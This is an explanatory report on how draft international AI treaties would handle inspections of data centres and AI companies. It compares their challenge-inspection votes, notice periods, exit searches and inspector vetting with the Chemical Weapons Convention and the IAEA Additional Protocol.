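# Managed access and confidentiality limits on inspectors in draft AI treaties

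## What an AI inspection would look at and what could leak

Several published draft treaties on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would limit how powerful a system anyone may build, and would send foreign or international inspectors into data centres and AI companies to check compliance. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a company is following the rules may also see secrets that a rival company or state wants to copy. The arms-control answer is managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that hide secrets irrelevant to the treaty while still letting inspectors determine whether the company is complying. Managed access can fail by exposing secrets if the limits are too loose, or by helping a violator hide a breach if they are too tight.

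### Training, weights and compute

The AI models at issue consist of weights, numbers that determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on vast amounts of text or other data, measures its errors and slightly adjusts the weights. Inference is the use of the trained model, when chips compute answers without changing the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

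*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes three inputs to a model: data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute (the chips that do the calculation). It judges compute the easiest to govern because chips are physical objects. The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

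Treaty drafters use the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in training as a proxy for a model's danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas operations are fairly easy to define and measure. The paper calculates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the paper places near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

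A cap on compute alone would become less effective over time, because better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of about three each year. If that trend held, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after a treaty took effect would produce a model as capable as one that had needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. Two of the three drafts described next therefore also restrict research into better methods, which is why inspections would extend beyond the machine hall to code and staff.

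### Three drafts by private authors

The oldest of the three texts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposes banning the development, deployment, transfer, possession or use of any AI system above 10^24 FLOP, with national regulation of systems above 10^21 FLOP. Miotti wrote it at the AI company Conjecture. It sets up no inspectorate, but under Article VI the parties would negotiate in good faith to create an international agency for verification.

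The compute-cap draft has no article on confidentiality. In the preamble, the states express support for efforts to find "privacy-preserving methods of monitoring compliance with hardware regulations", but the later articles do not make this a duty. States would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips, and would accept that the reporting procedure must allow comprehensive verification, including the detection of secret facilities. Article V(4) leaves investigation by independent evaluators to a protocol that the states would negotiate later. AI developers would have to share what they learn about dangerous capabilities through an official channel, but the draft does not say who may read it. A government deciding whether to sign could not tell from this text what an evaluator might see, keep or pass on. Miotti names the Chemical Weapons Convention, which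 has rules for protecting secrets, among the models for the draft, so the gap is more likely to come from postponing the rules on inspection than from a lack of precedents.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building artificial superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. This draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models beyond 10^23 FLOP. States would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before they start. An International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would conduct inspections through its Technical Secretariat, under a council of 15 states. The drafters write that they are "not policymakers" and not well versed in international law.

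In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published the revised text by Scher and colleagues that the following sections call the November draft. It keeps the book draft's thresholds but changes who does the inspecting. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose Coalition Technical Body coordinates verification, but member states would do much of the checking themselves. A training run above 10^22 FLOP could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility had both approved it in writing. This affects the risk of leaks because the person reading a company's code could represent the government of its main foreign competitors, whereas under the book draft that person would work for an international agency.

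All three texts are proposals by private authors, and no state has adopted any of them. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 presents the November draft as an example of what an agreement could look like. Scher and colleagues (2026) republished the draft that July in the IASEAI conference proceedings, and still conceded in the abstract that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

### What inspectors would examine, and whose secrets it holds

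The book draft and the November draft are detailed enough to show what an inspector would handle. In both, the basic unit is the covered chip cluster, a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The state must declare each cluster and open it to monitoring.

| Object | What inspectors would receive | Whose secrets are at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A register of locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, renewed at least every 90 days | The company's; the state's, where an army or intelligence service owns the chips |
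| Use of the chips | Camera images, readings of power, heat and network traffic, declarations of each workload, repeat runs to check the declarations | Users' and cloud customers'; the state's |
| Training code | All code for a reported training run, before the run begins | The company's |
| Training data | Supervised access to all of it | Those of the people and firms described in the data; the state's, if any of it is classified |
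| Weights | Checkpoints (saved copies of the model) on request | The company's |
| Staff | Interviews, employment records, reports from auditors inside selected organisations | The company's; the employee's own privacy; the state's, for defence work |

The training data would expose the most people. Scher and colleagues say it may contain personal identifying information, health records, classified material, trade secrets, and banking data subject to secrecy laws. The patients and bank customers concerned would not take part in the negotiation, and neither would the users whose requests pass through the chips during inference. For these users, a note in both drafts calls for verification methods that keep inspectors away from "military secrets or sensitive user data" on the chips. The note sets this goal but does not specify which methods to use.

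Staff matter because so few people can do the work. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and quote the head of one Amazon research laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the resources to build a leading model. Interviewing a few hundred researchers about their work is feasible, but the interviewer could learn nearly everything a company knows. The book draft intrudes more on researchers' private lives than the November draft, since it would allow monitoring of their whereabouts as well as their employment.

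Company secrets get less attention than state secrets in the literature on verification. Harack and colleagues focus on state secrets and reason that mechanisms good enough to reassure armies and intelligence agencies could, in most cases, protect commercial and personal information too. That is plausible for data that stays on a machine, but less convincing for training code, where the secret may be a single idea that an engineer can remember after leaving the building. Such ideas can be very valuable. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2.

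### The nuclear and chemical precedents

The drafters had nuclear inspection as a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not use nuclear material to make them. For its first decades under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspectors concentrated on facilities that states had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) collects experts' explanations for this narrow scope, including a belief that far-reaching access was politically unacceptable. Iraq then came close to building a bomb in secret while under inspection, and the discovery of its programme after the 1991 Gulf War led governments to strengthen the system.

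The main result was the Additional Protocol, an agreement based on a model text that the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it declares more, including some non-nuclear sites, and gives inspectors complementary access, which is the right to visit places that routine inspections don't cover. In 2021, 132 states had such a protocol in force alongside a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The right is limited because governments feared intrusion and doubted whether their constitutions would let them open arbitrary places to inspectors. The protocol appeals to drafters of AI treaties because they also need to monitor declared sites and find undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues suggest that the body policing banned AI research might learn from how the IAEA carries out complementary access.

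The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997 and with 193 parties, bans the development and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects declared facilities and monitors the destruction of stockpiles. States have declared 97 former production facilities to it. Both later AI drafts adopt the CWC's challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, usually at the request of another state party. Under the CWC, a party can request one at "any facility or location" on another party's territory. Because most data centres are private, the convention is also a relevant precedent for bringing private industry under a treaty, as the United States did through an implementation act in 1998.

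### Transparency against security

A state has to reveal information to prove that it complies, and that information may make it less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off. Saddam Hussein, for instance, obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s partly because what they learned about his security apparatus could have helped foreign powers attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in part because effective checks would have meant collecting information, possibly including trade secrets, from the civilian biotechnology industry. The severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, whether a check can isolate the one relevant fact, and how much the other side already knows from its own satellites and spies.

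Missiles were fairly easy to inspect by these standards. Some American-Soviet treaties relied only on satellites and other national intelligence, and where inspectors did go on site, they mostly made simple measurements. Baker describes the precautions for these visits, such as escorts for inspectors, checks on their equipment, and pliable covers over the re-entry vehicles, which carry a missile's warheads. Inspectors could count the warheads without seeing how they were built. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, monitors at former missile factories stayed outside the perimeter, where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile.

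A data centre has no such gate. Satellites can find a large one by its footprint and power draw, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Measuring power, heat and network traffic from outside gives clues, but Scher and colleagues expect reasonable assurance to require some combination of cameras, monitoring mechanisms on the chips and inspectors in the building.

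Inspectors inside the building have to establish that a cluster did not train a forbidden model. To show this, the operator must account for what the cluster did do, and the more of its capacity the operator accounts for, the less remains for a hidden run. The evidence of compliance is therefore largely a record of lawful work, which is where the user data and state secrets are. Inspectors can count missiles under covers that hide secret features, but it is much harder to separate the secrets in a log of computations from the evidence of compliance.

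Copying makes a leak more serious than in a missile inspection, because someone who leaves with a copy of the weights has the model itself. The victim may never find out. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a set of data. Leaked weights or training methods would also spread the capabilities that the treaty is meant to hold back, defeating part of its purpose.

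Baker is less worried about secrecy, based on the nuclear record. States feared industrial espionage by IAEA inspectors, and Japan pressed for especially strict non-disclosure rules, yet nearly every state agreed to disclose where its nuclear energy facilities were. The United States and the Soviet Union also told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. They let inspectors get physically close to sensitive things. Baker concludes that preparation would reduce the secrecy problems of AI verification to a level that nuclear negotiators were able to manage.

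That conclusion gives the drafts only limited support, for two reasons. The preparation Baker describes includes secure, privacy-preserving ways to inspect AI chips, which still needed development when he wrote in 2023. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computation could not yet be verified, but could be after about five years of serious effort. Baker's argument also concerns a narrower kind of inspection, in which mechanisms built into the chips check large training runs. The book draft and the November draft would also give inspectors access to code, data and staff.

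Until the technology matures, Scher and colleagues see two options: continuous on-site monitoring or switching the chips off. States that kept the chips running would depend most on human inspectors in the first years of an agreement, when they would also have the least experience of protecting secrets from inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge leaks of sensitive information as a drawback of their proposal, but accept it because they think an unrestrained race to superintelligence would be worse.

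## Who can order an inspection and who can stop it

A state's secrets are safest if an unjustified inspection never begins, so the rules for deciding to inspect are the first protection against abuse. If any state could send inspectors wherever it liked, it could use weak accusations to look around a rival's laboratories. But a violator could keep inspectors out without having to hide anything if it or its friends could refuse an inspection. The CWC, the Additional Protocol, the book draft and the November draft each balance these two risks differently. The compute-cap draft has no rule yet for deciding to inspect.

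### The CWC: an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it

*Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the procedure for a challenge inspection. Parties should first try to settle their doubts by asking each other, and a state that is asked has 10 days to answer. A suspicious state can also put its question through the OPCW's Executive Council and ask for a group of experts to look into the answer. The article preserves its right to request an inspection at any time, without taking any of these steps first.

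The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. The request must stay within the scope of the convention and include all appropriate information behind the state's concern. The Director-General checks that the request contains what the convention's verification annex requires, helps the state complete it if necessary, and then starts preparing the inspection.

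The council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if three quarters of all its members vote against it on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The council then keeps the case under review, but its deliberations may not delay the inspectors.

Stopping an inspection takes the votes of three quarters of the whole council, or 31 of the 41 members it has according to a 2024 memo by FDD, a Washington think tank. Members who abstain or stay away therefore in effect help the inspection. Article IX does not specify whether the two excluded states still count towards the total. If they do, and both sit on the council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if nine of them decline. If they do not count, 30 votes are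 enough to stop it. Even a powerful state can lose its seat. FDD reports that in 2023 the OPCW's members voted Russia off the council for the first time.

The convention makes it hard to stop a request, so it deals with abuse mainly after the inspection. The council reviews the inspectors' final report and considers whether the accuser misused its right to request an inspection. If so, the council examines whether the accuser should pay some of the costs. This would be a weak deterrent in an AI treaty, because one look at a competitor's training methods could be worth far more than the price of an inspection.

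### The Additional Protocol: the agency decides

The IAEA can send inspectors without an accusation from a state. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reproduces the clause on complementary access, which gives the right of access to "the Agency". The IAEA's secretariat can therefore decide on a visit without a vote by the agency's Board of Governors. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* describes this as short-notice inspection authority.

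The protocol restrains the agency by limiting the purposes of a visit, which Article 4 ties to the types of location listed in Article 5:

- On nuclear sites and at other declared places with nuclear material, the agency may choose locations selectively, to assure itself that the state is not hiding material or activities.
- At most other locations, such as a laboratory that does nuclear research without nuclear material, it must have a question about whether the state's declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency to resolve.
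- At closed facilities, it may confirm that the state has really decommissioned them.

These limits were a compromise between the secretariat's first draft, which set no purpose for complementary access, and Japan's position that it should be allowed only to resolve questions and inconsistencies. Rosenthal and colleagues recount that governments feared frequent visits as well as intrusive ones, and that some felt the IAEA already carried out its routine checks too mechanically. The final text therefore forbids the IAEA to verify states' declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

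The preamble also requires the agency to keep the frequency and intensity of its activities to the minimum consistent with the protocol's aims. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints safeguards rules from the 1960s that already required as few inspections as would be effective. The Board of Governors is involved earlier, when it approves each state's protocol.

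The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers did not have to accept all of the protocol's measures. According to the foreword reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, each identifies the measures it considers useful and consistent with its treaty obligations. Rosenthal and colleagues summarise what the five offered in May 1997. The United States offered to accept the whole protocol except where information or locations of direct national security significance were involved. France and Britain included complementary access in their offers, but Russia and China left it out. The protocol is therefore a limited precedent for an AI treaty, under which the United States and China would most need inspecting.

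### The two AI drafts: no inspection without a vote

The book draft and the November draft use almost the same wording for the first steps. A party may request a challenge inspection "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities", a standard neither draft defines. The Executive Council can then ask for more information, propose an inspection or do nothing. It can also act on an analysis from the treaty body's Information Consolidation division, which collects intelligence from the parties, so a state could supply evidence without formally accusing anyone.

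Scher and colleagues present the CWC as the model for their procedure but reverse its default. A valid request under the CWC leads to an inspection unless the council stops it, whereas a request under either AI draft leads to one only if the council approves it. The council may refuse for any reason, and neither draft sets a deadline for its decision. A state must open the site within 24 hours, but that period starts only when the council calls for the inspection.

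A council that debated for ten days might send inspectors after a prohibited training run had finished and someone had copied the model elsewhere. Based on the figures Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100 chips, 1,600 such chips, costing about $50 million, could reach the prohibited 10^24 operations in about a week if they ran as efficiently as the 16.

The drafts differ in who votes. Under Article III of the book draft, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) each have a seat on the 15-member Executive Council, and the other ten members are elected for two-year terms. Each member has one vote and none has a veto. Article X requires approval by "a majority of the Executive Council", which most naturally means eight votes. But Article III mentions only "a majority", and the council can meet with ten members present, so a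 state requesting an inspection could argue that six votes are enough when only ten attend. Negotiators would need to settle this, because the difference could decide a close vote.

In the November draft, the council initially consists of the United States and China. A challenge inspection requires their consensus, so either country could block a request from any other state. The council may agree to admit other states later, and it may invite selected parties to take part in its debates without a vote.

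### One suspicion under four rules

Suppose state A has satellite images and records of chip purchases suggesting that state B is training a prohibited model in an undeclared data centre. Both states sit on the council. The table applies the four rules to this case, as if the two older treaties covered AI.

| Rule | What A does | Who decides | What B needs to stop the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
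| CWC | Sends a request with its evidence | Nobody has to approve it; the council has 12 hours to stop it | About 31 votes from other members; B may not vote |
| Additional Protocol | Passes its intelligence to the agency | The agency's secretariat | No vote is available, but a nuclear power could have left such visits out of its own protocol |
| Book draft | Sends a request, or passes intelligence to the agency's analysts | A majority of the 15 council members | Seven other members who also withhold their votes, or five who join it in staying away |
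| November draft | Sends a request, or passes intelligence to the coalition's analysts | The United States and China, by consensus | Only its own vote |

The book draft does not require B to abstain. If A votes for the inspection and B votes against it, A needs the votes of seven of the remaining 13 members. B could block the inspection by winning over seven of them, but a boycott would be easier. The quorum is two thirds of the council, so B and five allies could prevent any decision by staying away. Under the CWC's rule, a boycott would help the accuser, because an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.

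Under the November draft, only the United States and China sit on the initial council, and an inspection needs the consent of both. Either can therefore block an inspection of itself or of a friendly state that is not on the council. Every other party must accept an inspection whenever the two agree on one.

Scher and colleagues defend this structure by arguing that no AI agreement would be viable without both countries, so decision-making should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities" and accommodate both countries' strategic interests. They also want each side to get the assurance it needs while giving up as little autonomy as possible. These are arguments for joint control in general. In their note on challenge inspections, they call the mechanism critical because parties may fear that rivals will cheat if there is no credible threat of detection, but they do not discuss a request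 to inspect a council member.

Copying the CWC's exclusion rule would not solve the problem in a council of two. If the accused country could not vote, the accuser would approve its own request, so the United States could order inspections in China, or China in the United States, at will. Neither government would likely sign such a treaty. A treaty needs other voters or an independent secretariat to keep both the accused and the accuser from controlling the decision. The November draft has a secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, but each council member can veto its decisions.

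If a request were blocked, A would still have other sources of information. Both powers would run their own verification efforts using satellites and intelligence agencies, and the Coalition Technical Body would have to give them everything it receives, unfiltered. A could also raise its concern directly with B, which would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, A could ask the council to find a violation, but B could block that decision too.

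A could not enter B's data centre without B's consent, but the draft gives A more forceful options. Where there is credible evidence of prohibited work towards superintelligence, a party may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, such as cyber sabotage, seizing chips or destroying hardware in a military strike. A could therefore claim a right under the treaty to bomb the data centre. It should normally try measures such as sanctions first, but it does not need the council's approval. The council reviews the action afterwards, and A could block a finding against itself.

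This threat might persuade an innocent B to let inspectors in, particularly if A would treat a refusal as evidence of guilt. But if B refuses because, for example, the building also houses military systems, A loses its best way to discover its mistake before it attacks. Governments have chosen force over inspection even when they had the right to request an inspection. A week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed sites in Syria. The law article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets.

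The November draft's rule is probably the easiest for the two powers to accept, but it helps A the least in this case. It would work reasonably well against a third country that neither power wanted to protect. A challenge inspection of one of the two powers would in effect require that power's consent.

### The limit of 20 inspections a year

Both AI drafts allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory. The limit is meant to keep rivals from using repeated inspections to disrupt a state's industry or gather information. The CWC's Article IX has no fixed number and relies on its rules against unfounded requests. The Additional Protocol has only the general duty to keep activities to a minimum.

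The limit protects states less than it appears to, because the council can change it by the same vote that approves an inspection, which is a majority in the book draft and consensus in the November draft. Under the book draft, eight members who wanted a twenty-first inspection could first raise the limit and then approve the visit. The limit would still force them to take this extra step openly, and it would give states a reason to save their requests for strong cases. In the November draft, the limit would give the United States and China no protection beyond the veto they already have.

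A single quota also suits some states better than others, since 20 visits could cover every site in a country with two data centres but only a tenth of the sites in a country with 200. A violator might even try to use up its quota early in the year by making harmless sites look suspicious. Scher and colleagues describe many of the numbers in their draft as best guesses that need further study, and the quota would probably have to vary with the size of a country's AI industry.

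### Triggers that need no accuser

The voting rules discussed so far are useless if nobody asks for an inspection. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the CWC, even though the treaty strongly protects the accuser. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) offers the explanation that states do not use the procedure when a great power backs the violator. Accusing such a state may damage relations with that power, whatever the inspectors find.

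Their article proposes a new international organisation that would continuously monitor data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with measurements that operators volunteer. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation. The article came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026, where about 60 arms-control professionals, researchers and students worked with data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The database covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

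The explanation is plausible, but the article does not list the cases behind it, and Syria in 2018 fits it badly. Russia was Syria's patron, yet the United States and its allies openly accused Syria and bombed it. Automatic triggers would help where fear of the patron keeps states silent, but less where states have lost interest in inspection or already consider the case proven.

The AI drafts partly match this proposal. Their councils can act on the treaty body's own analysis, so no state has to make a formal accusation. But an inspection still requires a vote, and under the November draft B could still stop it. An automatic trigger would remove the need for both an accuser and a vote.

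Removing them would also remove the people who might notice a false alarm. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so activity alone does not reveal a violation. In data on power use, a permitted training run or a sudden rise in customers' requests could look like prohibited work. If a country had 500 monitored clusters and the system wrongly flagged one per cent of them each month, there would be 60 needless inspections a year, three times the limit in the two drafts. Each would expose a lawful operator's secrets.

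Setting the trigger higher would reduce false alarms but make it easier for a violator who knew the threshold to stay below it. The right setting would also keep changing, because AI capabilities change every six to 24 months by the article's estimate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of triggers to future work, so nobody can yet judge whether an acceptable setting exists.

One way to limit the damage would be to combine the trigger with the CWC's voting rule. An alarm would start preparations for an inspection, and the council would have 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority, with the inspected state having no vote. This would catch obvious errors without giving B a veto. But it would not help if there were no alarm. No one would volunteer measurements from a hidden data centre, so the system would have to detect it through chip sales or electricity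 use, and B's government might control the electricity data.

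## Notice, site perimeters and the choice of inspectors

After the decision to inspect, the inspected state has some hours before anyone enters the site. An honest state needs that time to put away secrets unrelated to the treaty, but a violator can use it to delete files or remove equipment, and inspectors still in transit cannot tell which is happening. Treaties therefore limit the delay and provide for monitoring of the exits. They also give the state a say in who the inspectors are.

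### What the warning is for

US law, in the text published by the legal research site Counsel Stack, permits IAEA complementary access only after the government has given written notice to the site's owner, operator or occupant, which it must do as soon as possible after hearing from the IAEA. Under rules from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the site can ask for a free advance team of officials. The team helps staff identify national security information and technology under arms-export controls before the inspectors arrive.

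An AI company would need similar help. Much of what a rival wants to know is in code and internal messages that many employees can open on their own computers, so staff would have to find and put away more than what is kept in a few locked rooms.

The American rule works well if the owner is innocent. But a private company might train a prohibited model without its government's knowledge, and prompt written notice would give the company most of a day to destroy the evidence. A government acting in good faith would want its own police in the building before the owner heard about the inspection. Article X, which governs challenge inspections in both AI drafts, does not specify who tells the operator or when.

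### From notice to entry

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has the most detailed timetable and the longest delay. Part X of its verification annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, requires the OPCW to name the site at least 12 hours before the team arrives at the point of entry, a place the inspected state has designated for inspectors to enter the country. The requesting state may withhold the exact location until then, but its request must give the site's size and type, so a friendly member of the Executive Council could warn the inspected state earlier.

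The two sides then negotiate the site's perimeter. The accuser proposes a line that runs at least 10 metres outside any building and does not cut through a security fence. The state has 24 hours from the team's arrival to accept this line or propose another, which must enclose the accuser's line and should stay close to it. Within 36 hours of arrival, the state must bring the team to the agreed perimeter or, if they disagree, to its own. Negotiations may continue there for up to 72 hours, after which the state's line becomes final. The state must therefore provide access within 108 hours of the team's arrival.

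A wider perimeter gives the state time and keeps the inspectors at a distance, but it does not exempt any building from inspection. The state must still provide access inside the accuser's original perimeter by the same deadline. The team can also use its own location-finding equipment to check that the state has brought it to the right place.

The wait is much shorter at most declared facilities. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arrival and can enter after a briefing of at most three hours. The long delay therefore applies to undeclared places, where a hidden violation is most likely. But an undeclared place may also be an army base or factory with no connection to chemical weapons, whose staff have never prepared for inspectors.

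Times in the following table run from when the state receives notice. The CWC times are based on the minimum notice of 12 hours, followed by the latest permitted time for each step at an undeclared site.

| Hours after notice | CWC | Additional Protocol | Book draft and November draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The state learns the location and the inspectors' names | The state learns that the IAEA wants access | The council calls for the inspection; officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it |
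| 2 | | Earliest entry to a place on a site where inspectors are already working | |
| 12 | The team arrives at the point of entry | | |
| 24 | The state begins recording vehicles that leave | Earliest entry in most other cases | Latest entry |
| 36 | The state accepts the accuser's perimeter or proposes its own | | |
| 48 | The team reaches the perimeter and starts watching the exits | | |
| 120 | Latest entry | | |
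| 204 | Latest end of an 84-hour inspection, unless the state agrees to extend it | | |

The Additional Protocol usually requires the IAEA to give at least 24 hours' notice, which guarantees the site some time to prepare. The AI drafts instead make 24 hours the maximum, which protects inspectors against delay but guarantees the site no preparation time.

The protocol requires less notice when inspectors are already present. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) gives a minimum notice of two hours for any place on a site that the IAEA wants to see during a routine or ad hoc inspection or a check of the facility's design. The Congressional Research Service adds that the agency may give even less notice "in exceptional circumstances". An inspector at a reactor can therefore ask to see a neighboring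 building while leaving little time to clear it.

A similar rule would suit declared data centres, where the AI drafts already provide for inspectors on site. An inspector who noticed unexplained cabling into a neighbouring hall could ask to see that hall within two hours. The current drafts would allow a delay of up to 24 hours for a challenge inspection of the hall, the same as for a secret site.

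The IAEA also makes some inspections without warning. The standard safeguards agreement reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book normally requires 24 hours' or a week's notice of a routine inspection, depending on the facility, but allows the agency to carry out some of them unannounced, on the principle of random sampling. A company under such a rule would have to keep secrets irrelevant to the inspection out of sight all the time. That is realistic for a machine hall that inspectors visit regularly, but much less so for offices where engineers work on code every day.

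The deadlines in the AI drafts would get inspectors into an undeclared site up to four days sooner than those in the CWC, but the CWC has standing arrangements that make its deadlines practicable. States must issue inspectors visas in advance, valid for at least two years, and arrange standing clearance for their aircraft. Each country's points of entry must allow a team to reach any site from at least one of them within 12 hours. A fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA 2020) likewise lists one-year, multiple-entry visas for IAEA inspectors among the duties under the Additional Protocol.

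Article X of the AI drafts has no such arrangements, so a state could meet the deadline for opening a site while the inspectors were still waiting for visas. An annex could fix this fairly easily. Preventing early warning through the council would be harder, because an accused state with a seat on it could hear the request discussed before the vote that starts the countdown to the deadline.

### Watching the exits

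In a CWC challenge inspection, the inspected state must begin collecting information on vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the inspection team reaches the point of entry. The state also gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives there, so a lorry could leave as much as 24 hours after the warning without being recorded.

At first the state may record traffic itself, using logs, photographs or video, or let members of the inspection team do so. The inspectors take over the monitoring when they reach the perimeter, and can then log and film traffic and inspect departing vehicles under managed access. If the state withholds full access to a vehicle, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle is unrelated to the suspected violation. The inspectors may not search people, employees' own cars as they leave, or anything entering the site.

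These exemptions would matter more for AI than they do for chemical weapons, because a person can carry out a drive holding a large AI model but not a production line. Chemical weapons inspectors can also take wipes and samples of air, soil and effluent in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter, and these may reveal traces of chemicals that the state has already moved. Deleting an AI model after copying it leaves no residue for such samples to detect.

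To address this, the AI drafts allow searches of people as well as vehicles from the moment of the call. Article X of the If Anyone Builds It draft (*Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*) allows officials of any party or of the international agency to carry out the searches. The November draft gives the power to "officials from a Party". Neither draft exempts private cars or specifies which party's officials should carry out the searches.

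This power would create a new way for secrets to leak. An engineer going home might have company code on a laptop and private messages on a phone. The accused state has the right to approve only the inspection team, so the officials at the gate could be a rival's intelligence officers whom the state had never accepted. The drafts require inspectors to take "absolute care" of sensitive information, but it is unclear whether these officials count as inspectors. It would be safer for the officials to seal a suspicious device and keep it there under joint guard until the approved team arrived.

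Gate searches would be most useful for keeping hardware on site. Removing a thousand or more AI chips and their servers takes lorries and labour, and an undeclared cluster of that size is itself a violation. If officials stop the chips from leaving, the inspectors will find strong evidence even when the operator has wiped every disk.

The searches would do little to preserve evidence of what the chips had computed. An operator could delete the training logs or send the model abroad over a network in far less than 24 hours. Officials could perhaps treat network traffic as part of the site they are allowed to watch, but encryption would hide its content, and a cloud data centre sends large amounts of data for its customers anyway.

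A physical perimeter may also enclose only part of the evidence. Scher and colleagues mention the case of a company in one country whose employee in a second country remotely operates chips in a third. The code, logs and saved models could be in any of the three. A request to inspect the chips would alert people at the other two locations, where nobody would be monitoring the exits.

A digital equivalent of exit monitoring would require the operator to stop deleting files and cut outside connections until the inspectors arrive. Article X in both drafts contains no such order. Customers could lose service for up to a day at every inspection under such an order, and the CWC forbids exit monitoring that unreasonably hampers a facility's normal operation. A less disruptive order would keep the connections open but require the operator to preserve its files and a record of outgoing traffic. A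 violator could disobey either order, but would then have to explain the missing records.

The problem is smaller at declared clusters. Cameras and power readings would already have produced a record before the call for an inspection, and an operator could not erase copies that inspectors held elsewhere. The November draft would also let the treaty body restrict the bandwidth between chips and the data centre's network. Scher and colleagues intend this restriction to help inspectors distinguish inference from training, but it could also slow an attempt to move a model off-site. None of this equipment would be in place at an undeclared site.

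### Approving and refusing inspectors

To guard against spying, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* also let the state examine the inspection team's equipment at the point of entry and turn away anything that does not match the approved description or lacks the OPCW's authentication. The deadlines keep running during this check. In an AI inspection, even an ordinary phone or drive would need such scrutiny.

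The state has much less control over what inspectors take with them when they leave. CWC inspectors have the same personal inviolability as diplomats, and their papers and records are also inviolable. Inspectors may also send coded messages to headquarters. These privileges protect an honest inspector from intimidation, but they would also protect a spy, so it matters a great deal which inspectors the state admits.

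Under the CWC, states vet inspectors long before any accusation. The OPCW sends each state the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of its proposed inspectors. The state has 30 days to refuse any of them, without giving a reason, and silence counts as acceptance. It can object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the state has notice of an inspection, it may not seek to remove anyone on the team. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council.

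The standard IAEA safeguards agreement gives states somewhat more control. The agency proposes each inspector by name, the state has 30 days to answer, and the agency can designate only inspectors the state has accepted. The state can also ask the agency to withdraw an inspector later, and the clause sets no waiting period. Both systems depend on what a state knows about the people on the list. A state with a large intelligence service might recognise a suspicious career, but a small state would probably have to trust the agency.

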